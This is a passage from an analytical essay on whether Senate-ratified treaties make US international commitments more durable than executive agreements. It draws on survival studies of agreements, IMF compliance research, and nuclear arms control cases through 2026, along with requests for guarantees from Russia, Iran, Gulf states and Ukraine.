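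The Taiwan Relations Act has been in force more than two decades longer than the treaty it replaced, and no president can repeal it alone, which gives Taiwan real protection against a hostile successor to Carter. But a president who wanted to do less for Taiwan could delay an arms sale or judge that smaller quantities were enough. Taiwan could not complain of a breach, because it is not a party to any agreement under the act. The large majorities that passed the act in 1979 were better evidence of what Congress wanted than of Carter's intentions, since Congress had strengthened his bill.

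### When a court removes the president's power

A government that bargains with the president alone also has to consider whether the president can legally carry out the bargain. In 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, to impose tariffs on most American trading partners. South Korea and other governments then promised investment or trade concessions in exchange for lower tariffs.

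On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The law lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found that this word does not ordinarily include taxation. They noted that the government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs, and everyone in the case agreed that the president has no inherent power to impose them in peacetime.

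Three of the six justices in the majority, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, added that a president needs clear permission from Congress for a step of such economic importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough to decide the case. The dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, read "regulate" to include tariffs.

The ruling removed the legal basis for many of the tariffs that the trade deals were meant to reduce, but it did not cancel any of the deals. Importers could seek refunds of the duties they had paid, while foreign governments had no similar way to recover the concessions they had made to avoid those duties.

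Trump quickly turned to a 1974 law that allows a temporary surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days. This was awkward because government lawyers had told an appeals court in the same litigation that the law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. He set the surcharge at 10 percent worldwide, so countries that had negotiated lower tariffs generally faced the same surcharge as countries that had not.

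The surcharge was due to expire on July 24 unless Congress extended it (Wiseman, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, 2026). The administration planned to replace it using section 301 of the same 1974 law, which permits tariffs on countries found to engage in unfair trade practices. In June it had proposed new tariffs on imports from sixty economies (Atlantic Council, *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?*, 2026). In July Trump also justified 50 percent tariffs on many Canadian goods on a legal ground that no court had tested (The Daily Star, *Trump tariff wall set to stay after Supreme Court blow*, 2026).

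The ruling limited Trump's means of imposing tariffs, but it did not affect the separate laws he used for tariffs on cars and steel, and he had other ways to tax Korean goods. South Korea still had reason to fear new tariffs if it abandoned the deal, which helps explain why it passed its investment law three weeks after the ruling.

The case also shows that courts are most likely to act as a veto player when a challenger can prove personal injury. The importers could do so because they had paid the tariffs, but such injury is hard to prove in a case about leaving a treaty. Even so, the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, a year after Trump announced the first of them in February 2025. A foreign government that needs relief sooner, or that wants the United States to keep a promise in which no private company has money at stake, can expect much less help from the courts.

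## Whether ratified treaties and constrained governments prove more reliable

Martin's theory implies that treaties should outlast executive agreements, while Yoo expects agreements approved by both houses to last longer than treaties. Scholars have looked for evidence by following thousands of American agreements, comparing democracies with other governments, and testing how voters react to broken promises. American treaties last longer than executive agreements, but it is much less clear that ratification is the reason.

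### How long American agreements last

The largest study is by Nyarko, who followed 7,966 agreements the United States made between 1982 and 2012, about 5 percent of them treaties. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's yearly list of agreements it considers in force. A companion guide names the agreements that have disappeared since the previous edition. About 20 percent of the agreements ended during the study, after an average of 7.3 years.

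Most of the agreements were still in force when the study ended, so he could not average their lifespans. An agreement signed in 2010, for example, had had only two years in which to fail. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a drug trial. They use survival analysis, which calculates the share of remaining patients who die in each period. Applied to agreements, the method gives the yearly risk that one still in force will end, so researchers don't have to guess how long current agreements will last.

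Nyarko assumes in his main model that being a treaty multiplies this risk by the same factor throughout an agreement's life. He controls for the president who signed each agreement, its subject, the partner country and the party balance in Washington. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the analysis.

In a working paper, Nyarko puts the chance that a typical agreement made in 1982 had ended by 2012 at 15 percent for a treaty and 50 percent for an executive agreement. The second figure is probably too high. Both seem to come from a graph of the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risks over time and can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent, and one of 0.15 to about 14 percent, so the gap is still large. These probabilities nearly match two other figures in the paper, 40 and 14 percent, which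 he describes differently.

The typical agreement in this calculation is a defense agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan, because that subject, partner and president were each the most common in the data. But only 1 percent of defense agreements were treaties, so the 14 percent figure is largely a projection from treaties on other subjects. Extradition has the opposite problem, since 94 percent of those agreements were treaties, leaving few executive agreements for comparison.

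Nyarko also tested Martin's explanation. If treaties last because only committed presidents make the effort to win ratification, their advantage should be greatest when ratification takes the most effort. Nyarko split the agreements by the president's strength in the Senate, measured by how many seats each party held and how consistently its members voted together. A treaty's risk of ending was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when the president was weak (a coefficient of −1.315) and 31 percent when the president was strong (−1.171).

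The difference is in the direction Martin would predict, but it is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence "merely preliminary." The president's party held between 45 and 55 Senate seats when most of the agreements were made, so every treaty needed votes from the other party. A better test would include presidents who could get treaties approved easily, but the period had none.

Habit alone might also make treaties more reliable. Nyarko compares them to a child's "pinky promise." Linking fingers takes no effort, but children who always keep their pinky promises and sometimes break ordinary ones teach their friends which kind to trust, and so have a reason to preserve the distinction. Presidents could likewise reserve treaties for their most serious promises, even if the Senate vote were no harder to win than any other. This habit would be convenient for foreign governments, but a president who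 broke it could quickly make it less useful.

### The executive agreements in the comparison

The State Department's list does not separate sole executive agreements, which presidents make alone, from those that Congress authorized. Sole executive agreements are only a small share of the total, but if many were short-lived, they could make executive agreements in general look fragile. To test this, Nyarko assumed that the shortest-lived agreements, up to a tenth of the total, were all sole executive agreements and removed them. Treaties still lasted longer than the agreements that remained.

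That check is demanding, but it doesn't separate two kinds of congressional-executive agreement. Swaine notes in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that these agreements overwhelmingly rest on permission Congress gave in advance. Hathaway's case for replacing treaties concerns agreements that Congress approves after negotiation, which are so rare that they barely affect the average. Nyarko's main finding therefore does little to refute her case. He later tried to isolate these agreements but could identify them only up to 2000.

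### Agreements that were meant to end

An agreement can also disappear from the list because it has served its purpose. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that Nyarko left out the most important influence on an agreement's lifespan, which is how long the parties meant it to last. She compares a finished agreement to treatment for a broken limb, which nobody calls a failure when the patient stops coming to the hospital because the bone has healed.

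One of her examples is American food aid to Taiwan. The two governments made four successive agreements in the 1950s and 1960s, changing the products and quantities as conditions changed. The first agreement included tobacco and tallow, but some of the later ones did not. Each agreement was short-lived, but the cooperation lasted for years, and both sides gained from being able to revise the terms.

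A fixed term can make a promise easier to keep. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to raise and stabilize the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They compromised on an agreement that would expire and could be renegotiated. Each country could accept its quota for a few years, but might have broken a permanent one. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined without an end date, because it was departing from its free-market principles to protect Latin American economies during the Cold War.

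The coffee agreement was an Article II treaty, and it eventually dropped off the State Department's list. The convention against racial discrimination, also a treaty, has no end date and remains on the list. But a government can easily make a permanent promise if it is vague enough. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements demanded more of the United States than the convention did, because the convention required little change in existing US practice.

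She also examined 76 agreements involving the United States, part of a random sample of 234 from around the world. The American executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as commodity prices, and far more likely to have a planned end date. Planned endings could produce a gap as large as Nyarko's even if the United States were equally faithful to both kinds of agreement. Suppose it abandons 10 of every 100 early, whatever their form:

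| Outcome after 30 years | 100 treaties | 100 executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The United States abandons it early | 10 | 10 |
| It expires as planned | 4 | 30 |
| It is still in force | 86 | 60 |

In this invented example, 14 treaties and 40 executive agreements have ended, but a partner was equally likely to be let down under either type of agreement.

Nyarko has two possible replies. The first, which Swaine reports, is that an end date can itself be a sign of unreliability. A government that doubts its partner may insist on a short agreement, and a president who promises only five years has made no commitment beyond that. The second is that Nyarko compared agreements on similar subjects. If commodity deals are short because prices are unpredictable, controlling for subject removes some of the difference, and controlling for it did not change his estimate much.

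Neither reply fully answers Koremenos's objection. Nyarko's 38 subject groups are broad, and a single group can contain both a one-year food shipment and an open-ended research agreement. The objection would fail only if treaties also lasted longer than executive agreements with the same planned duration. Koremenos has not shown otherwise, and her sample of 76 is small. But Nyarko's results cannot rule out that presidents simply use treaties for long promises and executive agreements for short ones.

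### Why agreements ended, and who chose their form

Swaine makes the related objection that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one, and only the first is evidence about American reliability. Swaine adds that an agreement can stay on the list long after it has stopped mattering, or while one party is violating it.

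The climate convention, for example, would have counted as a healthy treaty on the State Department's list throughout 2025, when the United States had all but stopped taking part in it. The Paris Agreement would count as having failed twice, although American participation in the two agreements rose and fell together.

Swaine also questions whether the choice of a treaty reveals much about the president. Senators sometimes make that choice, although signaling theories generally assume that the president does. Senators, rather than the Soviet Union, insisted that SALT II be a treaty. Presidents may also choose a treaty when they are confident of approval and want to avoid an argument about the Senate's rights. Foreign governments often have to commit before they know which route a president will take, especially in multilateral negotiations.

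Treaties could also last longer because senators are more likely to demand a vote on agreements they expect to have large effects, and governments may keep such agreements longer because they matter. Agreements among several countries are a likely example. In Nyarko's data, 20 percent of these were treaties, compared with 5 percent of all agreements. Koremenos notes that they may be harder to replace than agreements between two countries because more governments have to accept the replacement.

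Swaine's objections weaken the case for predicting how long a treaty will last from how long earlier ones did, though they do not show that the Senate's vote is worthless to a partner. A government deciding whether to trust an American arms treaty learns little from the durability of American tax treaties.

### Willing states and restrained states

Countries, like presidents, choose which promises to make. They may keep a treaty because it restrains them, or they may have ratified it because they already meant to do what it required. In the second case, ratification shows which states are willing to comply but does nothing to keep a state compliant if it changes its mind. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares this problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, comparing them with those who declined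 will show more about who wanted the drug than about whether it works.

Her case was Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that accepted it were up to 27 percent less likely to impose restrictions, and argued that making a public legal promise put their reputations at stake.

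The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of these observations, and the others did so in 76 percent. But von Stein found that much of the improvement came before countries accepted, as the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the last four years beforehand. During those years, after accounting for economic conditions, their behavior was indistinguishable from that of countries that had already accepted.

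The IMF first encouraged members to remove their restrictions, and usually urged them to accept Article VIII only once they had done so. A country might also have removed its restrictions early to build a good reputation before making the commitment. Von Stein considers this less likely, because countries complied best in the year they accepted and somewhat less well afterward. A government trying to impress investors would have had little reason to relax so soon.

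To separate willingness from restraint, she jointly estimated which countries accepted the article, how they behaved afterwards, and how the others behaved. Her model allows for influences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's real enthusiasm for open markets, which could make it more likely to accept the article and less likely to restrict payments. These influences accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the usual method had attributed to the legal promise.

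Among countries in their first year without restrictions, those that had accepted the article were 13 percent less likely to impose new ones than similar countries that had not. By the second year, acceptance made almost no difference, whereas the usual method had estimated the effect at 23 percent.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. They argued that a treaty can both select willing states and restrain them, so evidence of selection does not disprove restraint. They also objected to the strong statistical assumptions in von Stein's model. When they compared countries that had accepted the article with closely matched countries that had not, they found effects close to Simmons's original estimates. However, matching can make countries alike only in ways that researchers have measured, while von Stein's argument concerns unmeasured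 differences, so both sides rely on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

If von Stein is right, ratification can still help a partner judge the present leader's intentions. She suggests that accepting Article VIII was demanding enough to deter governments that did not mean to comply. But she concludes that the promise does little to restrain a state once the conditions behind it change.

Article VIII also shows that barring exit does not ensure compliance. A country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, but it can ignore the commitment without leaving the agreement. Countries that had accepted still restricted payments in about a quarter of the yearly observations.

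The finding may not apply to every kind of treaty. The IMF did not directly reward countries for accepting the article or punish those that refused. A country that breaks an arms agreement, by contrast, must expect its rival to rearm. But this threat comes from the rival's ability to respond and would exist whether or not a legislature had approved the agreement.

### Comparing governments

If domestic constraints make promises more reliable, democracies should be better allies than dictatorships, since their leaders usually need more people's consent to change course. Findings on alliances are mixed. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable, because power changes hands regularly and a new majority may not want to keep the old one's promises. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid in war.

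Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel looked more directly at changes of leader in a 2009 study of alliances between 1919 and 1989. They focused on cases where the new leader depended on different social groups from the old one, as when a party backed by labor unions replaces one backed by business. Such a change made nondemocratic states more likely to violate an alliance but made little difference in democracies.

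This is the more useful result for a government worried about its partner's next leader. The three scholars counted violations and did not treat an alliance that expired on schedule as one, which avoids the main weakness in Nyarko's measure. But democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways besides legislative approval, such as having independent courts, a free press, and rival parties that often agree about which countries are friends. The study cannot show how much of the steadiness came from a vote to ratify.

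Counting veto players gives a more precise measure of how constrained a government is. Edward Mansfield and Helen Milner found that governments with more veto players were less likely to enter trade agreements, as Putnam's theory implies. This creates its own selection problem. Suppose one country's veto players reject six of ten proposed deals, and the country keeps the other four. Another country signs all ten, keeps seven and breaks three. The first country has a perfect record, but it kept fewer promises than the second, and its record might be due entirely to the deals it turned down.

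Yonatan Lupu's 2015 study of human rights agreements offers better evidence that veto players restrain a government after it has joined. He found that the agreements improved a government's conduct more where the legislature contained more veto players. A leader who wants to evade such an agreement may need new laws, which legislators can refuse to pass. The result fits Tsebelis's idea that veto players protect the status quo, whatever it is. But it may not extend to agreements that limit weapons. Legislators and their voters benefit directly from protection against their own government, and they may care much less about a promise made for a foreign rival's benefit.

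Differences other than formal legislative power also matter. In a 2014 study, Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found that single-party autocracies cooperated more with other countries than autocracies ruled by one dominant individual or by the military. They used records of cooperative events between governments, which show how often states worked together but not whether they kept their promises. Even so, a government that classified its partners only as democracies or dictatorships would miss large differences among the dictatorships.

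### Do voters punish broken promises?

A legislature can restrain a president only if it acts, but voters might do so without the legislature. If voters punish leaders for breaking promises, and punish them more when the promise was a ratified treaty, then ratification would constrain a leader even where the law lets the leader withdraw without the legislature's approval.

Michael Tomz tested the first part of this idea in a 2007 survey experiment. He asked Americans to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then backed down. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but people thought less of the president who had made an empty threat. They evidently cared about consistency as well as the result. But a threat made in a crisis is very different from a treaty, and the person who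 breaks a treaty is often not the one who made it.

In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Chaudoin asked people about a president's trade policy and told some of them that restricting imports would violate a trade agreement. The agreement mattered mainly to people who had no strong opinion about trade. Those who already favored or opposed restrictions mostly judged the president by the policy. Appealing to a promise may therefore be least likely to sway the voters who care most about an issue.

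Security alliances may influence public opinion more strongly. In experiments published in 2021, Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were much more willing to defend a country when told that the United States had an alliance with it. None of these experiments isolates the effect of ratification, which would require describing the same promise to every participant and changing only whether the Senate had approved it.

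Chaudoin's result is discouraging for a partner worried about the next president. A president who won election while attacking an agreement has many supporters with firm views on it, and they are unlikely to mind when the president withdraws from it. Trump campaigned against the Iran deal in 2016, and the voters who agreed with him would have had more reason to complain if he had kept it.

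## Arms control by legal form, and what foreign governments ask for

Averages over thousands of mostly routine agreements are a poor guide to arms control, where a government that limits its missiles while its rival secretly builds more could lose a war. If a legislature's approval makes promises more reliable, it should make a difference in arms control.

### Eight promises about nuclear weapons

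American presidents have made nuclear promises in several legal forms. Two of the treaties below never won the Senate's consent.

| Promise | Vehicle | Approval | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Article II treaty | Senate, 88–2 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses; Senate, 88–2 | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to its limits |
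| SALT II, 1979 | Article II treaty, never ratified | No vote | Both sides largely observed it until the United States passed a limit in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Article II treaty | Senate, 93–5 | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Nonbinding pledges | None | The United States made its cuts; Russia's record is disputed |
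| Comprehensive test ban, signed 1996 | Article II treaty, never ratified | Senate rejected it, 48–51, in 1999 | Presidents continued a pause in explosive tests that began in 1992 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Article II treaty | Senate, 95–0 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Article II treaty | Senate, 71–26 | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

Legal form is a poor guide to whether arms control commitments lasted. Presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, which almost every senator had supported, and for years kept to the main terms of two treaties that the Senate never approved. However, the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, while the limits in SALT II, one of the unapproved treaties, held for only seven. Eight famous cases are not enough to calculate a success rate, but their histories show why governments kept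 or dropped each promise.

### Observance without approval

Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II and made clear in office that he would not seek its ratification, which ended even the limited duty that a signature creates. Yet in May 1982 he promised not to undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had the Navy dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over SALT II's limit of 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads.

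Reagan had practical reasons for restraint. The treaty limited the largest Soviet missile to ten warheads, and American officials worried that the Soviet Union could expand its arsenal faster than the United States. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, so a large breach would not stay secret for long. Cheating would have brought only a brief advantage before the other side responded.

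But observance was incomplete. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to cut its force of about 2,500 missiles and bombers to 2,250, and Moscow did not make those cuts because the treaty never took effect. Washington also accused Moscow of deploying a type of missile that the treaty prohibited. Both governments found it easier to stay under a ceiling they were already near than to dismantle weapons they wanted to keep.

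Reagan announced in May 1986 that SALT II would no longer constrain American forces. That August the House, which has no vote on treaties, tried to hold him to the limits by denying money for weapons that exceeded them. The provision did not survive negotiations with the Senate. In November the Air Force exceeded one of the limits by equipping one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

Congress had more influence over nuclear testing. A 1992 law paused American tests for nine months, then permitted a few more, and banned them from October 1996 unless another country tested. Bill Clinton extended the pause and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. By the time the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the statutory ban had lapsed because India and Pakistan had tested in 1998. No ratified treaty or statute then required the United States to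 stop all testing, but no president resumed explosive tests over the next quarter-century.

Self-interest probably explains most of this restraint. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, compared with about 45 by China, and could check its warheads with laboratory experiments and computer simulations. If testing resumed everywhere, its rivals would learn more than it would. The case is therefore weak evidence that an unratified promise can bind a government that wants to break it.

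The pause in nuclear testing has become less secure. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret explosive test in 2020, which China denied. The test treaties that the United States has ratified still allow underground explosions of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, so a president who wanted to resume explosive testing would mainly need money from Congress.

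The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no treaty text. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces and surface ships around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Bush wanted to act before the Soviet Union lost control of its warheads, and a treaty could have taken years to negotiate.

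The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service this way. But the pledges gave neither side a right to inspect, and American officials have since accused Russia of failing to carry out all of its promises. The United States may eventually reverse part of its own pledges. Bush had taken nuclear cruise missiles off attack submarines, but in 2023 Congress, which had never voted on that promise, ordered the executive branch to develop a new missile of this kind.

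### What the Senate's vote added

The Senate's vote helped hold a president to the ABM Treaty, though not by preventing withdrawal. The treaty tightly limited defenses against long-range missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which hoped to build such defenses in space, announced a new interpretation that would let it test more of the technology. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record of the 1972 ratification and concluded that Nixon's officials had told the Senate that the treaty prohibited such tests.

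Congress then refused to fund tests that the traditional reading did not allow. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that presidents must interpret the treaty as the executive branch and the Senate had understood it at the time of the vote. The episode fits Lisa Martin's theory well, because the hearings had left a public record of what the United States had promised, and the administration needed money from legislators who could consult that record.

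None of this stopped George W. Bush from leaving the ABM Treaty. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the country needed defenses against smaller hostile states. Russia objected but did not end cooperation, and the penalty it imposed was mild. The day after the withdrawal took effect, it declared it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 arms treaty that had never entered into force.

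The INF Treaty prohibited a class of land-based missiles, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them under mutual inspection. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Legislatures on both sides had approved the treaty, but their approval did not prevent the alleged violation or the withdrawal.

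Inspection is one practical advantage of the treaties. Satellites can count silos but can't easily show how many warheads sit on a missile. New START let inspectors check, and the two countries carried out more than 300 inspections. A government could in principle admit foreign inspectors under a less formal agreement, but neither the observance of SALT II nor the 1991 pledges involved comparable inspections.

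### New START expires

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had used in 2021, so keeping the limits legally binding would have required a new agreement.

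In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned the offer down and let the treaty expire on February 5, 2026, without trying to negotiate a successor. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a broader arrangement that included China.

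A reported handshake deal at first seemed to be a small substitute for New START. The two governments would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that they were not holding those talks. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

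Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits. The Arms Control Association is unimpressed, noting that the three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

New START's limits lapsed in 2026 because the American president did not want them enough to keep them. The two-thirds rule was not the cause, since he could have accepted Putin's offer without a Senate vote. The United States did not break its promise either, because the treaty ended on the date both countries had accepted. Both governments had kept to SALT I's limits after they expired in 1977 because both still wanted them.

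### Russia asks for a treaty

Foreign governments keep asking for American ratification, which is odd if it adds so little. Their requests are useful evidence because these governments have their own security at stake and study Washington closely. But a request is also a bargaining move, and as Putnam pointed out, a partner may exaggerate its doubts to get better terms.

In November 2001, George W. Bush said the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 whether or not Russia signed anything. He preferred to rely on trust, though he offered to "write it down on a piece of paper" if necessary. Putin wanted a binding agreement. Two leading senators, Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, also insisted that any agreement come to the Senate as a treaty, so Russia's request only partly explains why Bush agreed to one.

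The resulting Moscow Treaty was about 500 words long. It provided for no inspections of its own, did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed, and allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. The limit applied only on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Inspections under an earlier treaty continued until 2009, which made the lack of new ones less serious, but Russia still accepted very weak terms to get the legal form it wanted.

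A government worried mainly about the next American president would probably have fought harder over withdrawal, especially while Bush was leaving the ABM Treaty. Russia may also have wanted a treaty for status, since a treaty presented it as the equal of the United States. Putin could show the treaty to domestic critics who thought he had conceded too much. He may still have valued a binding promise, but the request alone can't establish how much he trusted one.

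The Philippines is an even clearer example of how a partner's domestic needs can drive such a request. Its 1987 constitution allows foreign troops only under a treaty that the other country also recognizes as a treaty. In 1998 the two governments made an agreement on visiting American forces, which the Philippine Senate approved but the United States treated as an executive agreement. When opponents challenged it as unconstitutional, the Philippine Supreme Court accepted a letter from the American ambassador saying that the United States considered itself bound, and did not require a vote by the American Senate.

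### Iran asks for a guarantee

Iran's requests are harder to explain by a desire for status. After Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal, Biden opened indirect talks in 2021 on restoring it. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal. American officials answered that Biden could not bind his successors. A treaty still had no chance in the Senate.

Iran then looked for substitutes. In February 2022 its foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the *Financial Times* that Western parliaments, including Congress, could at least issue a political statement supporting the deal. The statement would have had no legal force, and Congress was unlikely to make it. Iranian negotiators also wanted to store advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium, rather than destroy them. They also sought protection, if sanctions returned, for foreign companies doing business in Iran.

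These practical demands are the best evidence that Iran really feared another American exit. Stored centrifuges bring a government little prestige, but they would let Iran resume enrichment quickly if the United States left, which would make leaving less attractive to the next American president. Iran was trying to deter an exit without relying on American law.

The talks stalled in September 2022, partly over the guarantee and partly over an international investigation into Iran's past nuclear work. In June 2026 Iran settled for another nonbinding deal. It had less bargaining power because American aircraft had bombed its nuclear sites a year earlier. It may also have concluded that it could not get a deal with stronger legal form. The two governments were still negotiating in November, when Trump accused Iran of dragging out the process.

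### Saudi Arabia and Qatar settle for less

Saudi Arabia had good reason to worry about changes of president. Trump did not retaliate with force when drones and missiles struck its oil facilities in 2019, and Biden promised during his campaign to treat the kingdom as a pariah. In 2023 and 2024, Saudi negotiators sought a Senate-approved defense treaty similar to the one between the United States and Japan. The Biden administration was willing to pursue it as part of a larger deal in which Saudi Arabia would recognize Israel.

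The treaty's chances of passing depended partly on that condition, because many senators would support a promise to defend the kingdom only if it came with recognition of Israel. After the war in Gaza began, Saudi Arabia insisted on a path to a Palestinian state, which Israel's government rejected. The treaty needed approval in three countries, and their win-sets, in Putnam's terms, did not overlap.

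Reuters reported in November 2024 that Saudi Arabia had given up on the treaty for the time being and wanted a more modest military agreement. A year later Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with Trump at the White House. The administration's public summary mentioned closer cooperation and Saudi payments toward American costs, but no obligation to defend the kingdom. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia had also signed a pact with Pakistan under which each country would treat an attack on the other as an attack on itself.

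Qatar received a more strongly worded commitment in a weaker legal form, an executive order. On September 9, 2025, Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, although Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region. Within weeks, Trump issued the order, which declares that the United States will regard an armed attack on Qatar as "a threat to the peace and security of the United States" and provides for a military response if necessary.

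An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government, and any later president can revoke it in a day. Qatar signed nothing and gained no right under international law. Taiwan's American assurances are weaker, but they have a statute behind them. Still, Qatar needed to deter another attack quickly, and the order made clear what Trump would tolerate while he was in office. A treaty might have protected Qatar under later presidents, if 67 senators had agreed to it, but it would have taken longer than three weeks.

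Saudi Arabia and Qatar therefore accepted different compromises. Saudi Arabia spent about two years pursuing Senate approval, so neither case suggests that the governments thought it worthless. Both cases show that the difficulty of winning a Senate vote, which is supposed to make a treaty persuasive, also prevents many governments that want a treaty from getting one.

### Ukraine asks Congress

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It wanted binding security guarantees in return, but American negotiators would not offer a commitment to fight, which they doubted the Senate would approve. The Budapest Memorandum instead gave Ukraine weaker, political "assurances". Russia, which had also signed the memorandum, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

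Ukraine now wants Congress to back the American promise. In December 2025 a senior American official told Axios that Washington was ready to send the Senate a text based on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all (Ukrainska Pravda's *US confirms it is ready to ratify security guarantees agreement for Ukraine* (2025)). The following month President Volodymyr Zelensky said the document was "100% ready". He told reporters that it would go to Congress and Ukraine's parliament once signed, according to the German broadcaster DW.

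The signing did not follow. In November 2026 Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said in Berlin that Trump was prepared to act through Congress, Kommersant's *Кушнер* (2026) reported. But Kyiv had not seen any written commitment, according to Zoria's *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (2026).

Zelensky explains the request by saying he wants legal obligations that last for decades and do not depend on personal relations with Trump, who has about two years left in office (Костенко (2026), in *Зеленський заявив, що гарантії безпеки потрібні не на два роки президентства Трампа*). Status may also matter to him, and a vote in Congress would help him defend a painful settlement to Ukrainians. But his stated worry is the next president, and Ukraine's experience since 1994 gives good reason to believe he is sincere.

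Kushner wrote that Trump would approve a guarantee, subject to constitutional and congressional procedures, only if wider security arrangements made it extremely unlikely that anyone would ever invoke it (ForUA's *Кушнер назвав умову, за якої Трамп схвалив би гарантії безпеки Україні* (2026)). This condition is partly sensible, since a guarantee works best when it deters an attack. But it also weakens the signal, because a president who makes a promise only after being persuaded that he will never have to keep it reveals little about his willingness to fight.

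Kushner's wording also doesn't specify whether approval would mean a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an ordinary law. Either would give Ukraine more than it received in 1994. Zelensky plans to ask the next Congress, which Democrats will control, for more pressure on Russia if Trump can't persuade Putin to end the war by the end of the year (Ukrinform's *Зеленський звернеться до нового Конгресу США, якщо Трамп не домовиться з Путіним* (2026)). A treaty would still need Republican votes to reach two-thirds of the Senate.

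As of December 1, 2026, the two governments were still working out the terms, so Congress had no finished guarantee to vote on. Kushner and fellow envoy Steve Witkoff were due that day to give the Senate Foreign Relations Committee their first briefing on Ukraine, almost two years into Trump's term. Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, called the delay unacceptable, according to *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate* (Curran, 2026). The envoys had done little of the early consultation that Martin considers valuable.

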